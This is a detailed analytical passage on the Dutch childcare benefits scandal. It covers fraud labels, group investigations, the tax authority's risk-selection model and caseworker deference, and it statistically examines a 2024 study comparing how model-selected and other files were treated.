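A parent who could not repay her debt on the standard terms could ask for a personal payment plan, under which the service set a monthly amount that she could afford. After two years it stopped actively collecting the remainder, although for three more years it could deduct the money from her allowances and income tax refunds. The service refused such a plan if it thought the debt had probably arisen through intent or gross negligence, a label abbreviated in Dutch as O/GS.

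Parents with the label had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments. For the Vissers' €8,400, that means €350 a month. If they could afford only €75, they would have paid €1,800 over two years under a personal plan, and the other €6,600 would largely have gone uncollected. Parents who missed their instalments could have their car seized or be forced to sell their home. For parents with the label, collection had in principle no end date, and debt counselling services could also turn them away.

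Under *Kaders opzet/grove schuld*, the internal guidelines for these decisions, gross negligence included culpable carelessness and serious neglect. A parent met this standard if she should reasonably have understood that her conduct could lead to too high an allowance. Duration also mattered. In the examples given to staff, a parent who had claimed too many hours for three children over three years was grossly negligent, while one who had ended an excessive claim after a month was not.

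Staff at the national debt collection centre applied these guidelines. They usually considered whether a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence when she asked for a payment plan, so asking for help could lead to that label. According to officials' 2019 notes to the state secretary, the service refused about two-thirds of such requests on these grounds, often without a second official reviewing the decision. A common reason was that the parent had reported the end of her childcare late.

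At times staff gave parents the label without looking at their conduct. In February 2016 an internal memo proposed clearing a backlog of 7,000 requests for payment plans by giving the label "without further checks" to every parent with a childcare debt of more than €3,000 for a single year. Until then, staff had tested debts above €1,500 against the guidelines. The Tweede Kamer's questioning committee could not establish whether managers had adopted the proposal. The service's 2024 study later confirmed that during some periods a debt above a set amount led directly to the label, but it gives neither the amount nor the dates.

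The €3,000 threshold made the all-or-nothing rule even more damaging. The Vissers' missing €120 becomes a debt of €8,400, which is over the threshold, so they count as having acted with intent or gross negligence. If the service had calculated the debt in proportion to the costs they could not prove, it would have been €100.80 and nobody would have considered that label. The service used the size of the debt to judge how blameworthy a parent was, but the size depended largely on the service's own reading of the law.

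Some people were also labelled as fraudsters because of misunderstandings between offices. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, 2025) describes one case, based on an investigation by the accountancy firm PwC. The service's files had a box marked "1x1", which caseworkers could tick to show that a person needed further assessment. Staff at the debt collection centre had been told otherwise and believed that a tick meant proven fraud, which ruled out a personal payment plan. They were clearly deferring, but to a flag set by colleagues rather than to a risk score.

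Between 2012 and 2019 the service gave the label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people. After examining a sample, the government announced in 2020 that 94 per cent of the labels had been unjustified by current standards. The figure includes cases in which intent or gross negligence was not evident, but also cases in which officials had not properly recorded their reasons or explained them to the parent, so it does not show that 94 per cent of these people acted in good faith.

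### How often selection ended in a penalty

The service has counted how many labels and fines followed selection by the model:

| | Childcare allowance | Rent allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Selected applications | 26,054 | 66,828 |
| Followed by the label | 3,085 (11.8%) | 612 (0.9%) |
| Followed by a fine | 136 (0.5%) | 34 (0.05%) |

These figures do not support the claim that a high score was itself a ground for a penalty. About 88 per cent of the selected childcare applications did not lead to the label, and more than 99 per cent did not lead to a fine. A comparison with the rent allowance also weakens the claim, because the model selected applications for both allowances by the same method, yet the label was about thirteen times as common after a childcare selection. The service suggests that this may be because childcare debts were larger and more of them exceeded the threshold.

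But nearly one in eight selected childcare applications was followed by the label, and selection may have contributed indirectly. Selection led to a check, the check could create a debt, and for a time a large enough debt led to the label without further examination. Measuring the effect would require comparing this rate with the rate for checks that began in other ways, which the service has not published.

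The model was at most a minor source of the labels. Its selections for the two allowances together led to 3,697 labels, or between 11 and 15 per cent of the total. This percentage is a rough estimate because one figure counts applications and the other counts people, and because the total includes 2012 and 2013, while the count of selections does not.

### CAF investigations

Many parents came under suspicion because of the childcare provider they used. In the summer of 2013, the tax administration set up the *Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators*, or CAF, to pursue people who organised large-scale benefit fraud. When CAF investigated a childminding agency or childcare centre, the tax administration checked all the parents who used it. It had already used this group approach before 2013, when it stopped and checked the allowances of parents at several suspect providers.

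According to the Tweede Kamer's questioning committee, the service stopped payments to the whole group, sometimes abruptly and in the middle of the year, before anyone had examined an individual family. The law allowed the service to suspend an allowance quickly only on a concrete indication, normally something the parent herself had done or failed to do. The computer system had no function for such a suspension, so staff used a workaround they called the "soft stop". Caseworkers then demanded documents and examined them intending to accept no defects, however small. The service communicated its decisions poorly and dealt with objections slowly, and the officials who handled them were not independent of those who had made the decisions.

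The best-known investigation is CAF 11, the subject of a 2017 report by the national ombudsman on the treatment of 232 families. After consulting the fiscal investigation service and the public prosecutor, the investigators concluded that the childcare provider had not committed fraud. The suspicion against the parents had depended on the provider, but the tax service kept treating them as potential fraudsters. A family could have to repay several years of allowance because of one missing document. The highest administrative court later condemned the way the tax service had stopped the payments. In November 2019 an official advisory committee concluded that the tax service's approach had shown "institutional bias".

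Senior officials knew that the group approach would harm honest parents. They called it the "80/20" approach because they assumed that 80 per cent of a group were in the wrong and 20 per cent were not, though nobody had figures to support this. Even if the assumption had been correct for CAF 11, about 46 of the 232 families would have been innocent. In 2015 the officials noted that they should raise the "dilemma" of the 20 per cent with ministers. The item stayed on their list of action points for a long time and then disappeared, and the committee found no record of the outcome.

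In a related project, the Ministry of Social Affairs tried from the end of 2013 to force poorly performing childminding agencies out of business. It did this partly by having the benefits service stop the allowance of parents who used them and whose paperwork was defective, so that the agencies would lose their income. The project proposal called these parents "fraudulent", although it also said that most agencies and parents had something wrong with their contracts or timesheets.

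The 80/20 assumption was cruder than a risk score because it gave every client of a provider the same probability, which nobody had estimated from data. A CAF investigation did not require the model, although the team that screened cases could see applicants' risk scores.

By January 2024 the compensation scheme had recognised about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people the model had selected. By the end of 2025 it had recognised 43,753 parents in total. Even allowing for later recognitions of people the model had selected, most of these parents must have been harmed without the model selecting them in the years for which records survive. The selection did not necessarily harm the 5,500 either, because a parent could be selected by the model one year and included in a CAF investigation the next.

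### Records that followed a person

A check could affect a parent long after the caseworker had closed the file. The tax administration recorded suspicions in the *Fraudesignaleringsvoorziening* (FSV), or fraud signal register. Several divisions could add or change entries, using different standards. As Enbergs and colleagues described, a caseworker who found an entry often could not tell who had made it, who had changed it or what anyone had done about it. This made it hard to judge whether the suspicion was well founded. The administration closed the register on 27 February 2020 because it did not comply with European data protection law.

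The supervision list, which also supplied training examples for the model, contained people the service suspected of fraud or gross negligence. They stayed on it for an average of 4.8 years. Each further check gave officials another chance to find a defect, which could then seem to confirm the original suspicion.

Few of the checks started by the model led to an entry in the fraud signal register. The 2024 study sampled 1,200 applicants selected by the model and 1,200 selected by other means. Within a year of the check, the service had registered 28 applicants in the first group and 34 in the second. Caseworkers passed only six of the 2,400 files to a fraud team. The study could not count entries that other parts of the tax administration made, or any made more than a year after the check.

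The "treat differently" marker (*afwijkend behandelen*) was much more common, especially after selection by the model. A caseworker could set it at the end of a check, after which every change or new application by that person went to manual checking, whatever its risk score. One purpose was to prevent applicants from undoing the result. Without the marker, if the caseworker reduced the Vissers' allowance because they could not prove some of their hours, the Vissers could enter the same hours again the next day and receive the money automatically.

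The marker is a sensible precaution for a few weeks, but it could remain in place for years. If the Vissers report a pay rise the following spring, a caseworker has to deal with it, even though their income was never in question. The service's instructions were unclear about when to set the marker, so caseworkers used their own judgement. The later checks seldom led to new requests for documents, so the main consequence for most families was probably delay. The service has since deleted all markers more than a year old and tightened the criteria for setting them.

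## Three explanations of why flagged cases went unquestioned

Caseworkers could clear an application after checking it, but they lowered or stopped the allowance in most of the applications that the model selected, sometimes over one missing document. One explanation is that they trusted the model. Another is that the law and the fraud policy left them little to question. A third is that officials and politicians already suspected the people the model later selected.

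### Trust in the machine

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a human rights report on the model, provides much of the factual basis for the first explanation. Amnesty calls the model a black box, a system whose inputs and workings its users cannot see. The official who reviewed a selected application received no information about why it had scored high, and so could not test the grounds for suspicion, but could still label the applicant a fraudster. Parents could not test those grounds either, because they often got no answer when they asked what was wrong with their papers.

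The idea of automation bias adds a psychological step to these facts, and the argument then runs as follows:

1. The model sent caseworkers the applications that it ranked as most likely to contain errors.
2. Caseworkers knew that a risk selection had produced these files, but not why it had picked any one of them.
3. A person who receives an automated warning without reasons has nothing to argue against, so she tends to accept it and to search less hard for evidence that it is mistaken.
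4. Caseworkers therefore took gaps in these files as confirmation of an error, where they would have asked a question first if the file had reached them some other way.

The argument depends most on the third premise. The ministry accepts that caseworkers did not know why a case was selected, and adds that they did not know its score either. That answers a simpler argument, that officials obeyed a high number, but not this one, because the arrival of the file can itself serve as a warning. Hiding the score may even have made the warning harder to resist, since an official who saw a score of 0.55 would at least have known that, taken at face value, it gave the application almost even odds of being correct.

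Amnesty International's conclusion does not depend on the third premise. When the Dutch government objected that nobody had shown officials stopping allowances because of nationality, Amnesty replied that it had never claimed this. It did not accuse individual officials of choosing whom to investigate by nationality or of acting with discriminatory intent. In its view, the wrong had already happened by the time a caseworker opened the file. The model had made people without Dutch nationality more likely to be selected, with no objective justification, and selection suspended their payments and exposed them to harsh rules. This would be discrimination even if every caseworker had read every file with an open mind. Amnesty also describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal.

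Amnesty's account of the technology is less reliable. Analysts refitted the model's weights themselves and had a scorecard for each version, so they could see how it scored cases, although caseworkers could not. Amnesty wrote that a self-learning algorithm changes independently of its programmers, until perhaps no human understands how it reaches a result. It published this in October 2021, a month before the ministry's letter explaining the monthly run. The analysts' knowledge arguably strengthens the complaint about opacity, because the service could have given caseworkers the reasons for a score.

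### Harsh rules and fraud policy

The explanation given by the parliamentary questioning committee of 2020 centres on the fraud policy, the group investigations and a reading of the law that left no room for a family's circumstances. The ministry's later letters fit the model into this picture as a way of choosing whom to check. Put at its strongest, the argument is this:

1. The model decided nothing about an allowance. It only placed an application before a caseworker.
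2. The all-or-nothing rule, which the highest administrative court accepted, left the caseworker no discretion over a small gap in the proof.
3. A caseworker who followed the rule reached the same result in any file with such a gap, whether the model, a tip or a colleague had brought it to her.
4. Ministers and managers pressed for strict checks and set a target for the money these should bring in.
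5. The model therefore influenced who went through the procedure, but the procedure did the damage.

This argument depends on the third premise. If caseworkers treated files the model selected more severely than other files with the same defects, the rules cannot be the whole explanation.

In a letter of 8 December 2021, the state secretary for finance, Alexandra van Huffelen, gave the ministry's view that people whose applications the model ranked as most likely to be wrong had a greater chance of a large correction, because officials applied the law in a way that was too strict in hindsight. The 2024 inquiry committee quoted the letter in its answers to written questions about its report (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2024). Amnesty makes almost the same argument, that selection raised a parent's risk of falling victim to the harsh rules. The model still contributed to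 the harm under this explanation, because the rules posed much less risk to parents whose applications never reached a caseworker.

Testimony to the inquiry shows that caseworkers had little to weigh. Roeland Cooijmans, a former administrative judge in Rotterdam, had seen the service set allowances to zero because the child's address or postcode was missing from the contract, even though nobody disputed that the child lived at home and had gone to childcare. The committee's other examples include a wrong hourly rate and an error in the agency's fee. Parents had to fill in about 70 boxes on the form for each child, so small mistakes like these were easy to make.

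The financial target gave managers a reason to want more corrections. In what it called a business case, the service had agreed in advance to recover €25 million a year by fighting fraud. According to the Tweede Kamer's inquiry committee, when the service realized it would fall short, it began intensive checks on another 2,000 recipients whom it thought more likely to commit fraud. It took the staff for these checks from the department that handled objections and appeals, so parents who contested the result waited longer for a review.

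"Harsh law" describes this only loosely, because parliament never clearly chose the all-or-nothing rule. During the 2005 debate on the general act, State Secretary Joop Wijn promised that officials would recover money flexibly and consider what people could afford. The committee blamed the lack of political debate and the law's unclear wording for leaving the interpretation to officials and judges. By 2013 the ministries of Finance and Social Affairs both knew of the rule, but they disagreed about the article on recovery, and neither made a concrete proposal to end the practice.

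According to the Tweede Kamer's inquiry, the benefits service proposed a remedy at meetings in November 2014 and January 2015. It would base the allowance on the costs a parent had actually paid, possibly with an added fine. The service adopted that basis only at the end of 2019. Its former director, Gerard Blankestijn, testified that he had felt pressure from the Ministry of Social Affairs to keep to the strict approach. This evidence suggests that caseworkers had little room to question the outcome, and that senior officials and ministers had more but did not use it.

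However, the strictness of the law does not explain why caseworkers left out a step that protected the parent. In the service's own sample, they had mostly omitted the reminder that the law required. Stop-reminder letters were standard in several work processes, so the omission may have been routine rather than a judgement about anybody.

### Suspicion that came before the selection

One of the main conclusions of the 2024 inquiry is that the distinction between fraud, which is intentional, and error disappeared, so that people who made a small mistake acquired the name of fraudster. Another is that structural failings in risk-based supervision brought certain groups to officials' attention more often as possible fraudsters. Combined with what the ministry disclosed about the training data, these conclusions support a third argument:

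1. Officials and politicians associated fraud with certain groups, and counted ordinary mistakes as a sign of it.
2. Staff took the model's indicators, and many of its examples, from earlier checks and lists that reflected those suspicions.
3. The model therefore ranked members of these groups high, and the ranking looked like an independent finding.
4. Caseworkers who shared the suspicion found what they expected, and their corrections became new examples for the model.
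5. Officials were thus deferring to a belief that their own organisation had put into the model.

The second premise is critical because, if the selected groups did make more mistakes, the model could have learned this without anyone's prejudice. The records show that some training examples came from lists of people under suspicion, but not how much this affected the ranking, because the labels did not distinguish mistakes from missing documents.

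The confusion of error with fraud began when the model was commissioned. Blankestijn testified that the consultancy Deloitte had been asked for a self-learning model to predict which applications carried a higher risk of "errors and/or fraud". The Tweede Kamer's committee understood the original purpose as finding applications that were more likely to contain errors and so to lead to large recoveries. It found that the service, when using the model, confused the risk of a wrong application with the risk of a fraudulent one.

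The difference between finding mistakes and finding fraud matters to the person selected. Suppose 40 of 100 selected applications contain a mistake and two of those 40 are fraudulent. As a tool for finding mistakes, the model is right 40 times in 100. An official who thinks it detects fraud, and treats each correction as proof of fraud, will wrongly suspect 38 people, and the 40 corrections will seem to confirm her suspicions.

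The government's vocabulary made this slip easier. The tax administration said that it monitored for inaccuracy and described the work as supervision. Amnesty International classes the model as fraud monitoring because, in the administration's own policy documents from 2016, supervision served to detect both errors and abuse at an early stage. In the related field of social security, the Council of State had advised the cabinet to use the word "fraud" only for deception when explaining a new law on penalties. The cabinet kept the broader meaning, replying that fraud was a social concept rather than a legal one.

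Officials also acted on suspicions about groups without using the model. After an alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Some officials referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest". Amnesty cites such cases and the nationality indicator as evidence that the tax administration linked ethnicity with crime.

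The Tweede Kamer's inquiry describes a less obvious example, a project called Kef in which the benefits service and municipal health inspectors jointly selected childminding agencies to investigate. The selection was based on the assumption that an agency careless about the quality of care was probably careless about money too. The investigators who had suggested this also recommended research to test it, but the research never took place. Family relationships, such as one between a childminder and a parent, also counted as a risk, and neither the project leader nor the responsible ministry official knew whether anyone had checked that criterion.

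Kef investigated 88 agencies and passed 14 to the team that ran CAF investigations. The joint criteria included neither names nor nationality, but the CAF team asked for the childminders' names and addresses. In 2019 an official noticed a striking number of "exotic names" on the list and wrote that one could not rule out that somebody had filtered it by name after receiving it. The remark shows how poorly the administration controlled its data, but it is not evidence that anybody filtered the list.

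The Ghanaian search and Kef both date from 2014, when the model was already in use, so these examples show that suspicion existed alongside the model, but not that it came first. There is better evidence that it did. Officials were already checking the clients of suspect childcare providers as a group before 2013, and analysts trained the model's first version partly on cases from a forerunner of the fraud register.

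The committee explained in its written answers that "CAF" and "the CAF team" in the chapter on data use refer to the wider campaign against facilitators and everyone who took part, including those who added names, addresses and sometimes second nationalities to fraud signals. The chapter's findings about CAF therefore describe a practice across the tax administration and do not establish how the caseworkers who checked the model's selections thought about the parents.

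The committee argued that certain groups were selected because of how the system worked, not by accident. Officials saw people as members of a group with certain characteristics and "therefore" a higher risk of fraud. Single mothers, parents without Dutch nationality and those with the lowest incomes were affected more often. The committee did not investigate whether anyone had deliberately used nationality to single people out, and its argument can be true even if no individual official was hostile to these parents.

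### How the explanations fit together

All three explanations could apply to one family. The model might select the Vissers, the invented couple, because past checks had focused on people like them. The caseworker might read their missing €120 as confirmation that the flag was right, then apply the all-or-nothing rule. Amnesty's report contains elements of all three: opaque selection, ruinous rules and a prior belief about foreigners.

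A parent's expected loss is roughly *p* × *q* × *L*, where *p* is the chance of selection, *q* the chance that the check ends in a correction and *L* the average size of that correction. Suspicion built into the model raises *p* for some groups. Caseworkers' deference to the risk score raises *q*. The all-or-nothing rule raises *L*, and it also raises *q* when a caseworker would otherwise have ignored a small defect.

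Applicants for childcare allowance without Dutch nationality were about six times as likely to be checked as Dutch applicants, though other characteristics contributed to that ratio. The all-or-nothing rule made the Vissers' debt about 83 times what it would have been in proportion to the missing payment. Deference could increase losses by less. If careful checks would have led to corrections in 40 per cent of the selected files, rather than the actual 60 to 70 per cent, deference would have raised *q*, the share of selected files corrected, by between half and three-quarters. The 40 per cent is hypothetical, and few debts grew as much as the Vissers' did. But an official who takes selection as proof can also correct a file in which nothing is missing, which the rule alone would not cause.

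### The points in dispute

The explanations part company over how the caseworker judged the file and what would have changed the result:

| | Trust in the machine | Harsh rules | Earlier suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What influenced the caseworker | Knowing that a risk system had selected the file | The rules and the documents | Beliefs about the applicant's group |
| Treatment of the model's cases | Harsher than for equally incomplete files from elsewhere | The same as for equally incomplete files from elsewhere | Harsher for suspected groups, whatever the source |
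| Effect of showing reasons | Caseworkers can reject weak ones | Little or none | Depends on whether they share the suspicion |
| Effect of milder rules | Needless corrections continue, with smaller debts | Most of the damage disappears | Unequal checks and delays continue |

What officials knew has to be established separately for each office. Representatives of the tax administration told judges that a parent could get a personal payment plan, but she later could not. The inquiry committee heard that the representatives had believed she was not grossly negligent, but another department decided that question after the case was over. The judge and the representative could therefore both have thought the debt was manageable before a colleague's decision made it unmanageable. Likewise, proof that one team could see the risk score does not prove that the caseworkers could.

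A high correction rate cannot show whether caseworkers treated the model's cases worse. A useful model should select files with more errors, which should lead to more corrections even if caseworkers treat all files fairly. A fair test would compare files with the same defects that reached caseworkers by different routes. Worse treatment of the model's files would support trust in the machine as the explanation. If the route made no difference but the applicant's background did, the result would support earlier suspicion instead.

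Amnesty wants governments to stop using black box systems for work such as detecting benefit fraud, and to give the people affected meaningful information about the logic behind a decision even when a human makes it. Such information would help a parent whose selection rested on a mistake in the data. It would help the Vissers less, because a caseworker who knew every indicator would still find that they had not proved the payment of €120. Knowing the indicators might even narrow her search. If she learned that a small parental contribution had raised the score, she would probably begin with the payments, where the smallest gap could cost the family the most. Officials who saw a reason such as "no Dutch nationality" could recognise a biased selection, but some could also find their prejudice confirmed.

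The Dutch records don't clearly show what effect the model would have had under milder rules, because the service dropped the all-or-nothing rule only about a month before it stopped running the model. The comparison with the rent allowance helps only a little, since the two allowances also differed in the size of the debts and in what claimants had to prove. A better comparison would be a tax authority that also ranks people by risk but corrects only the items it cannot verify.

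## What officials knew about the score, and how they treated selected cases

Whether caseworkers could defer to the model depends on what they knew about its output. On 26 November 2021, a month after Amnesty International's report, the Ministerie van Financiën told parliament that caseworkers knew neither the risk score of a selected application nor the reason for its selection. In June 2022, the next state secretary for the allowances, Aukje de Vries, added that each case reached the caseworker with only the applicant's citizen service number, and that nobody could use that number to tell applicants apart by any other characteristic (De Vries, 2022, *Beantwoording van Kamervragen Azarkan (DENK) over het Risicoclassificatiemodel van Toeslagen*).

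This safeguard ended when the caseworker opened the file. She was instructed to compare the hours of care with the parents' income, and to look into the family relationship when children had a different surname from their parents. She therefore saw much of the information the model had used, and the family's names.

### What the work instructions told caseworkers

Caseworkers also knew more about the selection than the ministry's statement suggests. For current allowances, they followed Belastingdienst/Toeslagen's *Behandelkader Lopende zaken met hoog risico (IST-team)* (2015), an instruction on "current cases with high risk". In it, the service explained that its risk selection model picked these applications and that the riskiest went onto a list for investigation.

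Other instructions used similar language. Belastingdienst/Toeslagen's *Behandelvoorschrift ‘Risicoselectie’* (2014), which covers query letters, described the application as already "judged risky". The grounds were either the risk selection or a number less than six months old in the municipal population register. The two groups arrived in separate bundles, so a caseworker could tell which ground applied. Belastingdienst/Toeslagen's *Generiek Behandelkader IST-teams* (2017) listed the model, CAF investigations and municipal reports about addresses among the sources of cases, and described all these cases as posing a high risk "for some reason". The service's case system also listed the model's work orders under "high risk", which is how staff later found them for the *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*.

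The ministry's statement therefore seems accurate about the score and the individual indicators. The 2015 instruction contains no score and no directions for looking one up. But the caseworkers did know that an application had been selected because a model had ranked it among the riskiest of the month.

It is less clear what officials understood by "risk". In the 2015 instruction, the purpose of the check is to establish whether the award was lawful, and the word "fraud" does not appear. Elsewhere in the service, staff described the same selection as an anti-fraud measure. An internal brief of September 2017 for an evaluation of the supervision and fraud teams, *Evaluatie IST en Fraude*, traces the selection to the Bulgarian fraud of 2013. A caseworker who also saw it as an anti-fraud measure could have read "high risk" as "probably a fraudster", although her written instructions did not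 require this.

### Deference when only the selection is visible

Even without a score, caseworkers could treat membership of the riskiest group as evidence against a parent, and some examples in the 2015 instruction made it easy to do this without noticing. In it, the service advised caseworkers that an applicant for rent allowance who gave an exact rent was less risky than one who gave a round figure. It also told them to check whether the hours of childcare were realistic for the household's income. The model used very similar indicators, one for rents divisible by ten and another for the working hours needed to justify the care. A round rent could therefore help to get an application selected, and the caseworker could then count it again as new evidence that the selection was right.

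Caseworkers could also form expectations from their own results. They lowered or stopped the allowance in about two-thirds of the selected applications, so someone who had handled a few hundred would expect the next one to be wrong. Suppose that a bank statement is missing twice as often from files with a real error as from correct ones. If 65 per cent of files contain an error, a missing statement raises the probability of one to 79 per cent, but if only 10 per cent do, it raises the probability to 18 per cent. This reasoning is statistically sound if the earlier corrections were right. It justifies looking further into a file, but it is weak grounds for deciding that a particular family has not paid for its childcare.

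Caseworkers had little room for judgement in the final decision, but more in the steps before it. They decided whether a file was risky at all, and could close it with a clear written reason if it was not. If they had doubts, they chose between a letter, which the service recommended for high risk, and a phone call, which it recommended for lower risk. The Ministerie van Financiën wrote on 8 December 2021 that they also decided whether to request a few documents or complete proof over a longer period.

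How much proof a caseworker requested could largely determine the result. If a parent has a 2 per cent chance of lacking proof for any one month, the chance of at least one gap is 6 per cent over three months and 52 per cent over three years. A caseworker who took the selection as a warning could therefore find more defects by asking for more proof, and under the all-or-nothing rule a single defect would lose the parent the whole allowance.

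Belastingdienst/Toeslagen also required caseworkers to establish "with certainty" that the applicant's details were correct. If doubt remained about any detail and the applicant could not remove it, the applicant had no right to an allowance. Seeing an application on the list of the riskiest readily gave caseworkers a reason to doubt it.

In the same instruction, the service gave parents some protection by asking caseworkers to take an "open and broad view" and telling them not to contact the applicant if existing records already settled the amount. But if a parent's reply was incomplete, the next step was to stop the allowance, normally from 1 January of the year in question. The version history lists a passage on reminders added in September 2014, but the June 2015 text has no reminder step between the incomplete reply and the stop. A caseworker who stopped an allowance without a reminder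 may therefore have been following instructions, so the missing reminder is weak evidence of what she thought of the model. The service entered "none" in the document's field for consequences to the citizen, though this may refer only to the selection itself.

### The officials who did receive scores

The benefits service had a screening team that assessed reports of organised abuse and helped decide whether to start a CAF investigation. In its letter of 8 December 2021, the Ministerie van Financiën told parliament that these investigations had not involved the model.

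On 21 April 2022, after questions from the media, the Ministerie van Financiën corrected this. Staff had in fact added risk scores to the screening team's assessments. The team could pass this information on to officials working on CAF investigations, the fraud teams and the intensive supervision teams. The intensive supervision teams also checked the model's monthly selections, so some of their members could have learned a person's score this way, even if they did not see scores in the monthly work.

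De Vries said her predecessor did not yet have this information. If so, the ministry did not know who had used the scores when it assured parliament, in the same two weeks, that caseworkers had not seen them. The assurance may still be right, and the 2015 instruction is consistent with it.

The ministry then hired PwC to find out who had used the scores between 2013 and July 2020. PwC delivered its report on 5 May 2023, and the Ministerie van Financiën summarised it for parliament on 1 June. The report largely confirmed the correction of 2022. The screening team had carried out a first analysis of each report of abuse, called a quick scan, and PwC traced the scores' part in several CAF investigations that the benefits service's own teams had carried out:

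- In three quick scans, the scores helped to bring about an investigation. The records disagree on how many people these investigations covered.
- In two other cases, staff gave the scores as a reason for an investigation on the assignment form. One of the two went ahead. It covered 41 people, 15 of whom lost at least one allowance.
- Two investigations began with a sample of people whom staff had tested partly on their scores. They covered 130 people. In one of them, between 12 and 63 people lost an allowance, and the outcome of the other is unclear.

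The service also used the scores in projects in which several public bodies investigated suspicious addresses. It took part in 73 of these projects. In 18, staff consulted the scores to decide whether to join, and in 10 they used them to choose addresses. They proposed 107 addresses at least partly because of a score, and 56 of these only because of it. At least two of the participating bodies had to select an address before anyone investigated it, and the records do not show which of the 107 met this requirement. Allowances later changed at 11 of the 107.

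The selection of the 56 addresses is the clearest documented instance of officials relying on a score alone. At that stage, officials were choosing which addresses to examine and had not yet decided what anyone was owed. Staff also continued to use the scores for these projects until mid-July 2020, more than seven months after the model's final run. By then, a family could have moved, found work or separated, leaving its score out of date.

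PwC found no sign that scores had been shared with other public bodies or with officials supervising ordinary taxes. Inside the benefits service, data analysts had also provided scores on occasional request, for example to supplement reports of organised fraud before the screening team existed. Nobody recorded these requests, so there may have been more cases than those known. The investigations with a clear count covered 171 people, while the monthly selection led to checks on about 79,000. Most people the model selected were checked only by a caseworker who did not have the score.

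### The 2024 study of 2,400 files

The service's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, addresses the treatment of those people directly. It appeared in December 2024 and compares 1,200 applications selected by the model with 1,200 that reached caseworkers in other ways, half of them for childcare allowance and half for rent allowance. The researchers tested two null hypotheses:

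- caseworkers did not treat the model's applicants more harshly than applicants in other checks;
- the treatment did not lead to later disadvantages for those applicants.

The childcare comparison files came from a procedure called "high allowance, high risk". The service selected applications whose yearly amount exceeded a threshold, on the assumption that a larger allowance carried a larger risk of error. The aim was to contact applicants before awarding the money. The rent comparison files belonged to people who already had a "treat differently" marker, which sent every later change to manual checking.

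The researchers drew equal numbers of files from each year for both groups, because the instructions changed over time. They also sampled by outcome. Each group of 600 had 100 files in which the caseworker had stopped the allowance, 100 with a large cut, 100 with a smaller cut, 100 with no change and 100 with an increase. The other 100 belonged to people whom the compensation scheme had recognised as victims.

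The coders were caseworkers at Dienst Toeslagen who had never handled the model's selections. As instructed, they recorded what their colleagues had done without giving an opinion on it. Two professors, Rick van Baaren in social and cultural psychology and Peter van der Heijden in statistics, validated the design and the results. They had also chaired the working group's meetings and helped to design the study, so their review was not fully independent. The main risk of using coders from the same organisation is that they share its idea of normal practice, although this can have little effect on simple counts of letters and phone calls.

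The researchers concluded that there were no indications of harsher treatment after selection by the model. They published counts without significance tests. These are the main results for childcare:

| | Selected by the model | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker sent a query letter | 448 of 600 (75%) | 499 of 600 (83%) |
| Reminder after no reply or an incomplete one | 71 of 221 (32%) | 14 of 197 (7%) |
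| Phone contact with the parent or a third party | 96 of 600 (16%) | 77 of 600 (13%) |
| New "treat differently" marker | 233 of 600 (39%) | 186 of 600 (31%) |
| Parent objected or asked for a revision | 67 of 600 (11%) | 81 of 600 (14%) |
| Service conceded the objection or revision | 46 of 67 (69%) | 51 of 81 (63%) |

Applicants selected by the model did no worse on most of these measures. They received far more of the legally required reminders, whereas caseworkers who took the selection as proof would be expected to send fewer. The difference in conceded objections could easily be due to chance, so it is not evidence that decisions on these applicants' files were less sound.

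The marker is the exception, with proportions of 0.388 and 0.310, a difference of 0.078. If caseworkers had been equally likely to set a marker in both groups, the best estimate of that probability would be the pooled proportion, 419/1,200 = 0.349, and the standard error of the difference would be √(0.349 × 0.651 × (1/600 + 1/600)) = 0.0275. The observed difference is 2.85 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about four times in a thousand. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2.5 to 13 percentage points.

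The researchers called this the largest difference between the groups but found too little evidence to reject their second hypothesis. Only 7 of the 233 markers led to a new request for documents, so the disadvantage was small, but the difference remains.

### What the totals conceal

The results for each outcome give a more mixed picture:

| Outcome of the check | Marker, model | Marker, comparison | Reminder, model | Reminder, comparison |
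|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance stopped | 91 of 100 | 51 of 100 | 6 of 88 | 6 of 53 |
| Cut by 45% or more | 49 of 100 | 24 of 100 | 18 of 30 | 2 of 31 |
| Cut by less than 45% | 26 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 19 of 27 | 0 of 23 |
| Unchanged | 3 of 100 | 27 of 100 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 28 |
| Raised | 7 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 9 of 14 | 2 of 23 |
| Recognised victims | 57 of 100 | 44 of 100 | 15 of 57 | 2 of 39 |

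When caseworkers stopped an allowance, they set a marker in almost every file the model had selected, but in only half of the comparable files selected for a large allowance. When they left the allowance unchanged, they were much less likely to set a marker if the model had selected the file than if it had been selected for a large allowance. This is hard to reconcile with a general distrust of anyone the model selected, since a caseworker who took selection as proof would presumably have kept watching parents even after finding nothing in their files. The caseworkers seem to have reacted to the result of the check, and more strongly when the file came from the model.

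Their instructions may explain some of this. Belastingdienst/Toeslagen advised setting the marker after a serious correction, and considered it unnecessary after a small one for an "apparently reliable" citizen. That wording left room for a caseworker's impression of the parent, which may have been worse if the parent was on a list of the riskiest applicants. The way the model's cases were selected may also explain some of the difference. According to *Uitsluitlijst RS werkbundels* (2017), a note on the script that excluded certain files from the model's selection, the script took account of "treat differently" work items from April 2017. If the selection then left out people who already had a marker, more of those selected could have received a new one. The study does not report how many parents in either group already had a marker.

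The advantage in reminders disappears among the parents who lost the most, those whose allowances were stopped. In this group, applicants selected by the model received a reminder in 7 per cent of the cases that called for one, compared with 11 per cent in the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sampling by outcome may explain part of this pattern. If reminders prompt parents to send the missing papers, their files end up among the unchanged or reduced allowances, while those of parents who never received a reminder remain among the stopped ones.

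Parents whose allowance was stopped also objected more often if the model had selected them, in 30 of 100 cases compared with 16. The service conceded 21 of the 30 objections and 10 of the 16. In a single comparison, a gap between 21 and 10 would arise by chance about three times in a hundred. The study makes dozens of comparisons, so a few gaps of that size would be expected, and some parents may have won because they had since found their papers. But harsh treatment mattered most for parents whose allowance was stopped, and the gap does not show in the combined figure for objections.

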